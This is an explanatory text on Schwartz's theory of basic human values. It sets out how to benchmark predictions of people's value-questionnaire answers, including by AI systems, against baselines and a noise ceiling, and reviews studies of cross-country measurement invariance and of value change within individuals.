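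A predictor that uses only the ranking can look accurate. Suppose it predicts 5 for benevolence, 4 for self-direction, 3 for security and 2 for power, for everyone. Emil's real answers are 6, 5, 3 and 2, and Farah's are 4, 4, 3 and 1. A profile correlation compares one person's predicted and real answers over a set of questions. Here it is .99 for Emil and .91 for Farah. But because the predictions are the same for both, they miss that Emil cares more about benevolence than Farah does.

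An across-person correlation compares predicted and real answers to one question across many people. A predictor that gives the same answer for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions don't vary. It scores well only if its predictions tend to be higher for people whose real answers are higher.

In the Israeli data, the group's average ratings on the PVQ correlated .95 with its average ratings on the Schwartz Value Survey. But when Schwartz compared individual students' scores on the same value, the correlations between the two questionnaires ranged from .44 to .70. Schwartz and Bardi likewise found a correlation of .93 between the average rankings of teachers and students, although the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values.

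Individuals fit the shared ranking less closely than national averages do, because averaging cancels out personal differences. In Schwartz's table, the ten average PVQ scores have a variance of about 0.36 around their mean, while students' scores vary around each average with a variance of about 0.98. A predictor that gave every student the group's averages would therefore have a typical profile correlation of a little over .5. An AI system with a profile correlation of .5 may have learned nothing specific to any individual.

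Across-person correlation can also mislead, because a predictor that guessed two points too high for everyone could still get a perfect correlation. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the errors. Profile correlations can become informative too if researchers first subtract the average answer to each question from both the predicted and the real answers, so that only a person's departures from the average count.

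### Stronger baselines

The next baseline predicts that each person will give the average answer for their country. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets, each with about 42,000 to 85,000 respondents, to examine how much value priorities differ between countries and how much people within a country share them. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity showed a pattern suited to measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. A country average should therefore improve on the world average only modestly for most values, and more for conformity. It cannot distinguish between people in the same country.

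Basic facts about a person predict their values a little better. Schwartz reports that in a representative sample of 5,867 Italians, age correlated most strongly with hedonism (−.35) and most weakly with power (−.07). Age therefore explained about 12 per cent of the variance in how much people valued pleasure, but only half of one per cent for power. Among 3,210 South Africans, education correlated .17 with self-direction and −.18 with conformity, explaining about 3 per cent of the variance in each. Differences between men and women were mostly small in both countries. Combining age, sex, education and religion would predict values better than using any one of them, but in these figures, most of the differences between people remain unexplained.

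In its pure form, the circle needs only the order of the values and an estimate of h² to predict one value from the others with the formula above. A stricter comparison is a regression, a statistical procedure that uses other people's complete questionnaires to estimate how much weight to give each visible answer when predicting a hidden one. A regression assumes no theory of values, so it picks up whatever regularities exist in the data, including those that the idealised circle gets wrong, such as uneven spacing or two items with similar wording. With enough respondents, it should do at least as well as the circle.

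The regression is therefore the most important baseline for any claim about AI. If a language model beat the population average but only equalled the regression, the result would show that the model captures how questionnaire answers tend to go together. That is a real ability, but a few lines of code can match it. To show anything more, the model would have to beat the regression using the same visible answers, or make good use of information that the regression can't use, such as a person's description of their own life.

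### The noise ceiling

No predictor can be right all the time, because people don't answer the same question identically twice. Schwartz reports two studies in which students completed the PVQ a second time, after two weeks in Israel and six weeks in Germany. The correlations between the two occasions were:

| Value | Israel, two weeks | Germany, six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Power | .84 | .77 |
| Achievement | .83 | .82 |
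| Hedonism | .84 | .65 |
| Stimulation | .74 | .76 |
| Self-direction | .66 | .70 |
| Universalism | .83 | .75 |
| Benevolence | .82 | .62 |
| Conformity | .86 | .72 |
| Tradition | .81 | .80 |
| Security | .88 | .70 |
| Average | .81 | .73 |

If the unstable part of a score is pure noise, the retest correlation equals the share of variance that is stable. A perfect prediction of the stable part would explain that share, so R² can be at most about 0.81 in the Israeli study and 0.73 in the German one. The corresponding maximum correlations are the square roots, about 0.90 and 0.85.

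A person's own earlier answers fall short of this ceiling because they also contain noise. In Israel, they correlated .81 with the later answers, which means they explained about 66 per cent of the variance. A good enough AI system could therefore predict a person's later answers better than the earlier ones do by averaging out the noise in many answers, without knowing the person better than they know themselves.

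These ceilings are approximate. Students may remember what they ticked two weeks earlier, which raises the correlation, and some may have changed their minds, which lowers it. The ceiling will also be lower for a single question than for an average of several, and lower still if the known answers are years old. For the nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues used answers from one sitting to estimate how closely each score correlates with the value it is meant to measure. In the samples that used the six-point scale, the estimates ran from .63 for humility to .87 for concern for nature. If an AI system predicted humility badly, the reason might be that the questions measure humility badly.

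The baselines can now go side by side. The figures come from different samples, so they show rough sizes only:

| Predictor | What it uses | Variance explained between people in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Population or country average | Nothing about the individual | 0% |
| Age alone (Italy) | One fact | 0.5% to 12%, depending on the value |
| The circle, fitted to the Israeli table | Nine other values | About 17% |
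| The circle, if h² were 0.5 | Nine other values | 40% |
| Regression on other respondents | All visible answers | At least as much as the circle, given enough data |
| The person's own earlier answers | The same questions, weeks before | About 53% to 66% |
| Noise ceiling | Perfect knowledge of the stable part | About 73% to 81% |

On the Israeli estimate, the circle accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of what anyone could predict about a person's answers. Most of what is stable in those answers is therefore specific to the person and not captured by the circle. An AI system that knew someone well could predict their answers much better than the circle alone.

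### How centring gives the answer away

Centring can invalidate such a test because it makes a person's scores add up to zero. If eighteen of the nineteen PVQ-RR scores, centred on the mean of all 57 ratings, add up to −0.7, the hidden score must be +0.7, regardless of the person or the value.

Rudnev and colleagues report the average correlations between the four centred higher-order values in the 2012 European Social Survey, which show how strong this effect is. A regression based on those correlations predicts openness to change from the other three values with an R² of about 0.98. This is well above the noise ceiling, so it can't be a psychological discovery. Within any one country, the R² would be exactly 1 for people who answered every item. It is slightly lower here because the correlations were averaged across countries and rounded.

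Small changes to the procedure don't remove the leak. If the researcher hides two values, the visible scores still give their sum. If some items count towards the average but not towards the value scores, as in the 2012 study that introduced the nineteen values, the total is no longer exactly zero but may be close to it. Schwartz describes another common correction, which leaves the ratings unchanged and adds each person's average rating as an extra variable. This also leaks, because anyone who has the overall average and all the other ratings can work out the missing one.

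Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the average from the visible answers alone and subtracting it from the hidden answer when scoring the prediction. If Dana's visible ratings average 4.2 and she gave a hidden item 5, the target is +0.8, which cannot be calculated from the visible answers. Researchers could also skip centring and predict the raw ratings, but they would then need another baseline that predicts every hidden answer from the person's average visible rating. Otherwise a system would get credit for detecting that someone ticks "very much like me" for nearly everything.

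### A fair test

A fair test would use new respondents, because the European Social Survey publishes its respondents' answers and a language model may have been trained on them. The sample should include adults of all ages and levels of schooling, from poorer countries as well as rich ones. With about 1,000 people per country, the random error in an across-person correlation is roughly .03, small enough to distinguish a predictor that explains 17 per cent of the variance from one that explains 25 per cent.

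Each person would complete the PVQ-RR, and the predictor would see the raw answers to some of the items. Researchers should hide all three items for a value together. If they hid only one, the predictor could copy the answers to the other two, which measure nearly the same thing.

A harder version of the test would also hide the two neighbouring values. In the idealised model with ten values, this should make little difference. With h² at 0.5, R² falls only from 0.40 to 0.36, because the far side of the circle carries much the same information with the sign reversed. A predictor whose score fell sharply without the neighbours would have been relying on similar items rather than on the opposition between values that makes the circle distinctive.

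Everyone in the sample, or a random half, would answer the same questions again a few weeks later. This would give a noise ceiling for these people and questions, which is better than using one measured on students in another country.

For each hidden value, researchers would then report the across-person correlation and the reduction in squared error compared with the country average, for the AI system, demographics, the circle and the regression. The most informative single number might be how much of the gap between the regression and the noise ceiling the AI system closes. A further check is to replace Dana's visible answers with those of another person of the same age, sex and country. If the system still predicts her hidden values equally well, it isn't using her answers.

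Researchers should fit the regression on some countries and test it on others, and do the same with any AI system that receives example respondents, because relationships between values can differ between countries. In the 2012 European data that Rudnev and colleagues analysed, openness correlated positively with self-enhancement in only 14 of 29 countries. Steinmetz and colleagues found that correlations also vary with the type of study. Features such as the choice of questionnaire and whether the respondents were students typically explained about 30 per cent of the variation in a given correlation across samples, and half of it for the correlation between tradition and universalism. A system trained on students' answers to one questionnaire should therefore also be tested on older people's answers to another.

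Results for each country should stay separate. Pooling them would reward a system for knowing that Ugandans value conformity more than Swedes do, even if it could not predict how one Swede's values differ from another's. A system might also do badly in a new country because people there understand the questions differently, which would be a fault in the questionnaire.

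## Tests of whether questionnaires measure the same values in every country

When predictions fail in a new country, people there may combine values differently, or they may only answer the questionnaire differently. Psychologists can test for the second possibility statistically. They call a questionnaire invariant if its items relate to the underlying values in the same way in every group, and they distinguish three levels of invariance. The Portrait Values Questionnaire often reaches the second level, but under the usual exact test, no version of it has reached the third across a large set of countries.

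### Three levels of invariance

The tests start from a simple model of a person's rating:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is, for example, how important tradition really is to a person, which nobody can observe directly. It is expressed in standard deviations from the average of a reference country. The loading is how many scale points the answer rises when the value rises by one standard deviation. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer.

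Configural invariance, the lowest level, means the same items measure the same values in every country, although the loadings and intercepts may differ. With metric invariance, each item also has the same loading everywhere, so researchers can compare between countries how values relate to other things, such as age or voting. With scalar invariance, the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can also compare countries' average values.

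Suppose that in Country A, answers to an item about following family customs equal 3.5 + 0.8 × tradition, plus error, and a predictor uses this formula in Country B. In one version of Country B, custom is so much a part of public life that everyone rates the item 0.8 points higher than equally traditional people in Country A do. In another, the translation is vague, and the item's loading on tradition is only 0.4 instead of 0.8.

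| Person's real tradition value | Prediction from Country A's formula | Expected answer in B if the intercept is 4.3 | Expected answer in B if the loading is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| +1 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| +2 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.3 |

With the unequal intercept, every prediction is 0.8 points too low, but people are still ranked in the right order. With the unequal loading, predictions are right for people with average values and get worse towards the extremes. The same mistakes occur when a predictor infers the value from the answer. If someone in Country B answers 4.3 and we ignore error, Country A's formula gives a tradition value of +1. The true value is 0 in the first version of Country B and +2 in the second.

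A low loading also makes an item less informative. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both countries, the item correlates .71 with tradition in Country A but only .45 in the country where the loading is 0.4. A predictor that combines several items would therefore give this one too much weight there.

To test for invariance, researchers fit the model to all the countries at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally force the intercepts to be equal too. If the questionnaire works the same way in every country, the fit should hardly change. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers usually accept a model at about .90 or above, and many treat a fall of more than .01 from one step to the next as a warning.

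### The European questionnaire

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, ran these tests on the PVQ-21 answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries from the first round of the European Social Survey. In every country, at least two pairs of values correlated so strongly that the model could not separate them, leaving between five and eight distinct values. For the joint analysis, the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven.

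In the separate country analyses, 59 of the 61 merged pairs of values were neighbours on the circle, which agrees with the theory. Maps of the same data also separated all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries. The merging is probably due to the small number of items, since two questions about a value give the model little information to distinguish it from a similar neighbour.

Davidov and colleagues also had to let four items in the seven-value model reflect a second value. Wanting to be rich, for example, conflicted less with conformity and tradition than the merged power–achievement value did. They suggest this is because power is closer to conformity on the circle than achievement is. After these changes, the CFI was .91, and it stayed at .91 when they made the loadings equal across countries. When they made the intercepts equal too, it fell to .82. The questionnaire therefore had metric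 but not scalar invariance, so researchers should not use it to rank all 20 countries on their average values.

Comparisons of fewer countries can still work. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let five items have different intercepts and could then compare the two countries on all seven values. Spaniards scored 0.91 points higher on security and 0.42 points higher on power and achievement, while Danes scored 0.40 points higher on hedonism. One of the five items was about being very successful, so Danes and Spaniards who care equally about achievement can be expected to rate that item differently.

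The merged pairs also complicate a prediction test. If a researcher hides someone's benevolence answers but shows the universalism answers, the predictor has seen something very close to the hidden value. A test on the PVQ-21 should therefore hide both values of a merged pair.

A follow-up, *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008), used the survey's second round, with 47,537 people in 25 countries. The seven-value model failed in 11 of these countries because at least one more pair of values could not be separated. The 11 included Britain, Ireland and Spain as well as Turkey and Ukraine, so the problem was not limited to poorer countries. In the other 14, the model fit acceptably when the loadings were set equal across countries (CFI .90), but not when the intercepts were also set equal (CFI .79).

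Davidov called it surprising that eight of the 11 failing countries had taken part in the first round, when the joint model had fitted. Passing the test in one round therefore does not guarantee passing it in the next. The model may have only barely fitted some of these countries in the first round, since the separate analyses of that round had found as few as five values in some countries.

Comparisons over time within a country were more successful. Davidov found equal loadings and intercepts across the two rounds in all 19 countries with data from both, although ten needed changes to the model first. Average values also changed little, with only 13 of 122 averages moving by more than 0.15 points in two years.

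### Longer questionnaires

Many researchers accept a weaker standard called partial invariance, in which at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. The PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, so one faulty item is enough for such a value to fail. A longer questionnaire with more items per value can still pass when one of them is faulty.

Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, tested this explanation with 602 students in Poland and 602 in Germany. All the students completed the PVQ-40, and Cieciuch and Davidov analyzed the answers twice, first using all 40 items and then using only the 21 closest to those in the European survey. Nine of the ten values, all except stimulation, reached partial scalar invariance with 40 items, but only seven did with 21, because hedonism and benevolence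 also failed. Since both analyses used the same people's answers, the difference must come from the choice and number of items.

The figure of nine is generous, however. Cieciuch and Davidov had to drop six of the forty items and merge conformity with tradition to get a model to fit. Full scalar invariance failed badly for the conservation values, where constraining the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI from .91 to .76. Poland and Germany are neighbours, and the samples were young and educated, so most international comparisons would probably show bigger differences.

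The 57-item PVQ-RR has had the widest test. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked its invariance in their 49 cultural groups, using a separate model for each higher-order group of values:

| Test | CFI with free loadings and intercepts | CFI with equal loadings | CFI with equal loadings and intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-21, 20 countries | .91 | .91 | .82 |
| PVQ-21, 14 countries | .91 | .90 | .79 |
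| PVQ-40, Poland and Germany (four models) | .92 to .96 | .91 to .96 | .76 to .95 |
| PVQ-RR, 49 groups: self-transcendence | .95 | .95 | .88 |
| PVQ-RR, 49 groups: openness to change | .94 | .93 | .82 |
| PVQ-RR, 49 groups: conservation | .94 | .93 | .87 |
| PVQ-RR, 49 groups: self-enhancement, adjusted | .96 | .94 | .82 |

Three of the four models had metric invariance. The self-enhancement model failed even the configural test on another measure of fit until Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed for similar wording in two pairs of items about success and wealth. It then came close to metric invariance. The model fitted better in more developed countries (its CFI correlated .55 with the Human Development Index), so scores for power and achievement probably need the most caution in less developed countries.

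The data failed the test for equal intercepts in all four models. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this with so many groups, and they did not look for subsets of countries that might pass. Some of the differences may also have come from the samples. Participants' average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, so comparing these two countries partly means comparing students with middle-aged adults.

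These results may not apply to the new items that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round, so researchers will have to test those items separately.

### What "approximate" invariance allows

The exact test requires two countries' loadings or intercepts to be equal. With thousands of respondents, it can detect differences too small to matter in practice. Since 2013, researchers have therefore also used a more lenient Bayesian test, in which the analyst assumes in advance that differences between countries follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a small variance.

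The larger that variance, the more lenient the test. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 per cent of differences should be within 0.2 of zero. With a variance of 0.05, the range is about 0.44 in each direction. For intercepts, these ranges are in points on the six-point answer scale, unless the analyst has rescaled the answers. Small differences do little harm if some items are slightly too high in a country and others slightly too low, because they largely cancel out in the average.

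In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) applied both tests to an early version of the nineteen-value questionnaire in eight countries, with 201 to 547 people in each. In the exact test, ten of the nineteen values had full or partial scalar invariance across most countries. In the approximate test, sixteen values passed with a variance of 0.01. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed, but passed after the researchers raised the variance to 0.02.

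Raising the limit after a failure makes the test less convincing. Cieciuch and colleagues asked whether their limits were too loose. They cited simulations in which variances of 0.01 or 0.05 did not bias conclusions, but said more research was needed on where to set the limit.

The choice of test can change how many countries are comparable. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) covers the three universalism items in 90 national samples, drawn from 15 countries over six rounds of the European Social Survey, with 173,071 people in total. Only 37 samples passed the exact test, even when one item's intercept was allowed to vary, while 73 passed the approximate test with a variance of 0.05. Switzerland and Denmark failed the exact test in every round because of the items on understanding people who are different and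 caring for the environment.

They then compared the average universalism scores from the different methods for those 73 samples. Simple averages of the answers correlated .85 with averages from the approximate model. According to the simple averages, universalism rose in Poland between 2002 and 2012 and stayed level in Ireland. The approximate model showed no change in Poland and a slight rise in Ireland.

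Zercher and colleagues concluded that the simple averages are biased, because only the approximate model fitted the data acceptably. But that model only just fitted, scoring .052 on their main measure, where a good model scores around .50. The permitted differences were also large compared with some differences between countries. Spain and Denmark, for example, differed by only 0.12 points on universalism and benevolence in the earlier study. The disagreement between methods is good evidence that small national differences are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the approximate averages are correct.

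*Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) extended the approximate test to all four higher-order values, also in 15 countries and six rounds. It reports 274,447 respondents, although Zercher and colleagues counted 173,071 for the same number of countries and rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant across countries in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation were invariant only in subsets of countries.

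Both kinds of test detect items that are out of line with the other items for the same value, but they can miss a shift that all of those items share. If people in a country rate all of a value's items half a point too high, and the items have similar loadings, the data look exactly as they would if people there really cared more about that value.

### Response styles and centring

Such shared shifts can come from response styles, which are habits of using an answer scale that have little to do with the questions. Some people agree with everything, which is called acquiescence. Others prefer the ends of the scale, the middle, or whatever answer seems most respectable. Strack and Dobewall found more acquiescence in less developed European countries, so acquiescence could distort comparisons between rich and poor countries.

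Centring removes acquiescence if the habit adds the same amount to each of a person's answers. It doesn't remove a preference for the ends of the scale. Suppose Ivo rates benevolence, security and power 6, 4 and 2, and Marta rates them 5, 4 and 3. Their centred scores are +2, 0 and −2 for Ivo and +1, 0 and −1 for Marta. Ivo may have stronger priorities, or he may just prefer extreme answers. Dividing each person's scores by their spread would make Ivo's and Marta's scores identical, but it would erase any real difference in how strongly they feel. Centring also doesn't remove differences that affect single items, such as the difference between Denmark and Spain on the item about success.

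Schwartz argues for centring because the scale should measure people's priorities and not how they use the scale. The shape of the maps gives this some support. Borg and Bardi forced the ten values onto a perfect circle using data from the 2012 European Social Survey. The stress, or mismatch with the data, was .101 with raw ratings and .045 with centred ones. They also cite research on people with little schooling, in which the five standard personality traits emerged clearly only after researchers corrected for each person's average rating.

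But centring could remove real differences between people as well as error and still produce a neater circle, because subtracting anything that affects all the ratings makes the contrasts between values easier to see. The average rating also accounts for much of the variation in the data. In the 2012 survey, the single dimension that best summarises the ten scores explains 34 per cent of their variance and correlates .994 with people's average rating.

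Borg and Bardi think this average has a meaning of its own because it correlated with a sense of direction in life and, between .14 and .24, with four other questions about well-being. Acquiescence could easily explain two of these four correlations, with optimism and self-regard, because those questions also ask people whether they agree. But the average rating also correlated .17 with how often people had felt energetic and .14 with their general health, and neither of those questions asks for agreement. So acquiescence in the narrow sense is unlikely to explain everything, although cheerful people may choose higher answers on any scale. Borg and Bardi also cite He and van de Vijver, who advised against correcting for response styles after finding that these styles overlap with personality and values.

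Centring also changes what a correlation means. Tradition correlated −.10 with health before centring and −.22 after it. The second correlation is based on how highly people rate tradition relative to their other values, so someone with a high centred score may still give tradition a fairly low rating. For all eight questions that Borg and Bardi examined, the strongest correlation with any of the ten values came from raw ratings.

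A model that predicts individuals' answers can use both a person's average visible rating and the differences between their ratings, without researchers deciding in advance which part is error. Researchers can then measure how useful each part is by testing predictions against withheld answers. The invariance results don't establish which part is error, because Schwartz and Cieciuch centred the ratings for their maps but not for their invariance tests.

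### Does non-invariance matter?

Some researchers think invariance tests are a poor guide to a measure's quality. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argued in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its "external linkages", its correlations with the variables it should be related to in theory. Their example was "emancipative values", an index of support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. They said the parts of such an index may be uncorrelated among individuals even when the index correlates strongly with other variables across countries. When Maksim Rudnev criticised the article on his blog, Welzel (2016) replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* that tests of internal coherence often lead scholars to reject measures that have "meaningful, important and powerful" links of this kind.

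Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argued that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of answer scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 6, the variance of the answers can't exceed (6 − average) × (average − 1). The standard deviation can therefore be as high as 2.5 in a country whose average is 3.5, but no more than about 0.98 in one whose average is 5.8. When nearly everyone in a country gives the top answer, the items have little variation to share, so loadings can differ between countries even if people understand the questions identically.

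Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The two groups disagree partly about what a score is. In the usual model, an underlying value causes the answers, so the items for it should correlate. Welzel's group treats the items as parts that together define the score, just as rent and food both count towards the cost of living even if they don't rise together. Meuleman and colleagues say the group gives too little theoretical reason for this. They also object that checking a measure against related measures across countries already assumes the scores are comparable.

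Another commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accepts that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but warns that bias can also produce the correlations that a theory predicts. If people in some countries agree more readily with everything, their averages will be higher on any two questionnaires that ask for agreement, and the two will correlate across countries even if they measure unrelated things. Welzel's group repeated its case in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) and Funder and Gardiner (2024) have also questioned the premises of invariance testing.

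Welzel's group is probably right that a failed test doesn't show that people misunderstood the questions, but that doesn't make individual answers easier to predict. If a loading is lower in one country because most people are near the top of the scale, a formula from elsewhere will still give the wrong answer there. And if two items don't correlate among individuals, a person's answer to one is little help in predicting their answer to the other, even when the country averages correlate strongly.

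### Prediction within a country and transfer between countries

Within one country, unequal intercepts are harmless. A predictor that learns from Danish respondents also learns how Danes typically answer each item, so it doesn't matter if Spaniards answer differently. An unusually low loading does matter, because the item then carries less information about the value, and even the best predictor will do worse. This lower accuracy doesn't show that people in that country are less consistent, or that an AI system understands them less well. Failure of the configural model is more serious. If two values can't be separated in a country, a test there can't show whether a system predicts them separately.

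When a predictor learns from one country and then makes predictions in another, unequal intercepts make all of its predictions for an item too high or too low. This error doesn't change the correlation across people, so the correlation can't reveal it. A small sample from the new country is enough to correct it. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.2, a sample of 100 people gives the country's average with a standard error of about 0.12 points. Researchers can then subtract each country's item averages from its answers. This also removes real differences between countries, but those don't matter for distinguishing people within the same country.

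Unequal loadings are harder to correct, because the predictor then gives the wrong weight to some of the visible answers, and estimating new weights takes many more people. With 100 respondents, a correlation near zero has a random error of about .10, which is as large as many of the correlations between values. The results so far suggest that unequal loadings are a milder problem than unequal intercepts, at least in the groups of countries where the same model fits.

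Even with a fully invariant questionnaire, an AI system's predictions might not transfer well between countries, because the values themselves may relate to each other differently. Davidov and colleagues tested this by forcing the relationships between the seven values to be the same in all 20 of their countries, and the fit was again too poor to accept. So if an AI system still predicts less accurately in some regions after researchers have corrected for national item averages, the items may be weak, or the system may have learned a pattern of values that people there don't share. Comparing the loadings in the two countries would help distinguish these explanations.

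## Studies that follow the same person

The correlations behind the circle come from comparing different people. A pattern across people need not hold within any one of them, as an invented example shows. Three people rate two opposing values in January and again in June:

| | Stimulation, January | Security, January | Stimulation, June | Security, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
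| Omar | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Priya | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In both January and June, people with higher ratings for stimulation have lower ratings for security. But between the two months, each person's ratings for both values rise. Someone who knew only the pattern across people and heard that Lena had come to care more about stimulation would wrongly guess that she now cares less about security, and would make the same mistake about Omar and Priya.

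Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts within a person, so following the same person tests his theory more directly than mapping a whole population.

### The circle in one person's ratings

An unfolding model puts people and values on the same map. The nearer a person's point is to a value's point, the more important that value is to the person. For PVQ answers, the researcher subtracts each rating from 6, the top of the scale, to get a target distance, so a rating of 2 becomes a distance of 4. A program then moves all the points to match the target distances as closely as it can.

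The program doesn't force the values into a circle, but if they form one, some people may fit badly. Someone who gives top ratings to stimulation and security and low ratings to everything else has no good place on the map, because those two values are on opposite sides of the circle and no point is close to both.

In *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) applied this model to 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults, two groups of British students (327 and 69 people) and 75 Iranian students. The values formed a circle in all five samples, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

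A ring of values is weak evidence by itself because the method can produce one too easily. Borg and Bardi explain that if the researcher calculates distances by subtracting the ratings from a number well above the top of the scale, all the distances become similar. The program then tends to put the people in a tight cluster with the values in a ring around them. A large enough number gives a perfect fit for any ratings. It is unclear which number to choose for centred ratings, which the 2017 study used.

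Borg and Bardi therefore repeated the analysis with raw ratings, for which the top of the scale is the natural choice. The circle appeared again in all five samples, but only on a three-dimensional map, where the third dimension mostly reflected each person's average rating. A flat map of the raw ratings from the 69 British students showed no circle.

Gollan and Witte started from the circle and checked how well each person's ratings fitted it. They found a fairly good fit for more than 70 per cent of Europeans and a poorer fit for the rest. Borg and Bardi consider unfolding more fundamental than this approach because it doesn't assume that the values form a circle or that they come in a particular order.

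But fixing the circle in advance has an advantage for studying individuals, because an unfolding program adjusts the positions of the values to suit the sample, including the people whose fit the researcher wants to judge. Gollan and Witte's approach is also closer to what a predictor has to do, which is to apply a known circle to someone new.

### Values from moment to moment

Questionnaires measure a person's general priorities, which may differ from what matters to them at a given moment. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) calls the general priorities value traits and the momentary ones value states. The study measured value states by experience sampling, in which participants answer short questions on their phones during daily life.

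*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) describes a study that sent 374 participants, most of them young women, seven prompts a day for a week. Each time, they wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, rated how important nine values were in that activity, and said how freely they had chosen it. Participants responded 37 times on average, for a total of 13,873 reports.

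The circle appeared in acts that people had chosen freely but not in other acts. This supports Schwartz's explanation, since a conflict between values can influence what people do only if they have a choice. It also limits how much the circle can help predict ordinary behaviour, much of which consists of things people have to do.

The importance of a value varied more within one person over the week than between people. The typical order of importance also differed substantially from the order in the questionnaires. Skimina and colleagues suggest that momentary priorities depend more on the situation than on general priorities. If so, where a person is might predict what matters to them at a given moment better than their PVQ scores do.

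Pooling reports from many people can mix differences between people with variation within each person, which the example of Lena, Omar and Priya kept separate. If adventurous people report more stimulation and less security all week, the pooled reports will show a conflict even if nobody's values conflict from one hour to the next. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) therefore separated the two, for both questionnaire scores and momentary ratings. Three overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults completed the PVQ-RR and a week of experience sampling at three times, five to seven weeks apart.

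All four resulting structures partly matched the circle and were stable over time. So, unlike in the invented example, the pattern within people does not usually reverse the pattern across people. But even a within-person structure summarises many people, and some of them may not follow it.

### Stability over months and years

The retest studies that Schwartz reported covered only two and six weeks, and longer gaps leave more time for real change. Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, followed four groups:

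| Participants | Questionnaire | Gap | Average retest correlation | Range across values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 first-year students, Britain | Schwartz Value Survey | 3 months | .64 | .48 to .76 |
| 811 school students, mostly in Germany | PVQ-40 | 9 months | .63 | .58 to .68 |
| 129 first-year students, Britain | Schwartz Value Survey | 1 year | .58 | .50 to .70 |
| 135 adults, Australia | Choices of most and least important values | 2 years | .41 | .26 to .58 |

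The figures for the Australians may be low partly because they had to choose between values on their questionnaire instead of rating them. Bardi and colleagues cite earlier results of about .60 over two years for people who had gone through no particular life changes.

Measurement error is part of the reason the school students' nine-month correlation of .63 falls short of 1. If Schwartz's average two-week correlation of .81 measures reliability, the correlation between their underlying values was about .78 (.63 divided by .81). Using the six-week figure of .73 instead gives .86. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different groups, but they suggest that most of the real differences between students lasted the school year.

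Individuals can change much more than their group's average does. Among the school students, the average score for power rose by only 0.19 points, but individual scores moved up or down by an average of 0.68 points. Some of that movement was error, but many students must also have changed in opposite directions, which cancelled out in the average. Correctly predicting the rise in the average would therefore give a system almost no information about which students had changed.

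Major life events might help to predict change. Bardi and colleagues asked the Australians which of 33 events, such as the death of a spouse or a change of school, they had experienced during the two years. They weighted each event by how disruptive it usually is. People with more disruption changed more, but the correlation was only .25, so disruption explained about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people changed.

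Tradition was the only individual value that changed significantly more in people who experienced more disruption, and disruption did not predict whether it rose or fell. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock may make some people more devout and lead others to abandon their religion. Someone who knew that a friend had been widowed could therefore expect the friend's attachment to tradition to change, but would have to guess whether it would strengthen or weaken.

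Change over decades is harder to study. Borg, Hertel and Hermann, in *Age and Personal Values*, made separate unfolding maps of 3,660 people under 21 and 9,973 people over 65 from the 2012 European Social Survey. The values formed similar circles in both groups, but the older people's points were closer to tradition, conformity and security. The program gives every person a point on the map, including people who fit badly, so the paper's conclusion that the model can represent everyone is too strong.

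The survey also compares different people, so the older respondents may have grown up with more conservative values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu examined this possibility in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, using data on 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years. They found few differences between generations, which makes this explanation less likely, at least in the Netherlands.

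### Whether values change along the circle

Bardi and colleagues mainly asked whether a rise in one value goes with a fall in its opposites. They subtracted each person's first score for a value from the second, then mapped the correlations between changes in different values. In all four groups, compatible values tended to change in the same direction and opposing values in opposite directions. The order of the values on the map was close to their order on the circle.

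One exception was that universalism and benevolence swapped places in three of the four groups, which matches the order Schwartz later adopted. Other exceptions are harder to explain. For example, among the students who answered again after three months, changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated −.26, even though the two values are neighbours.

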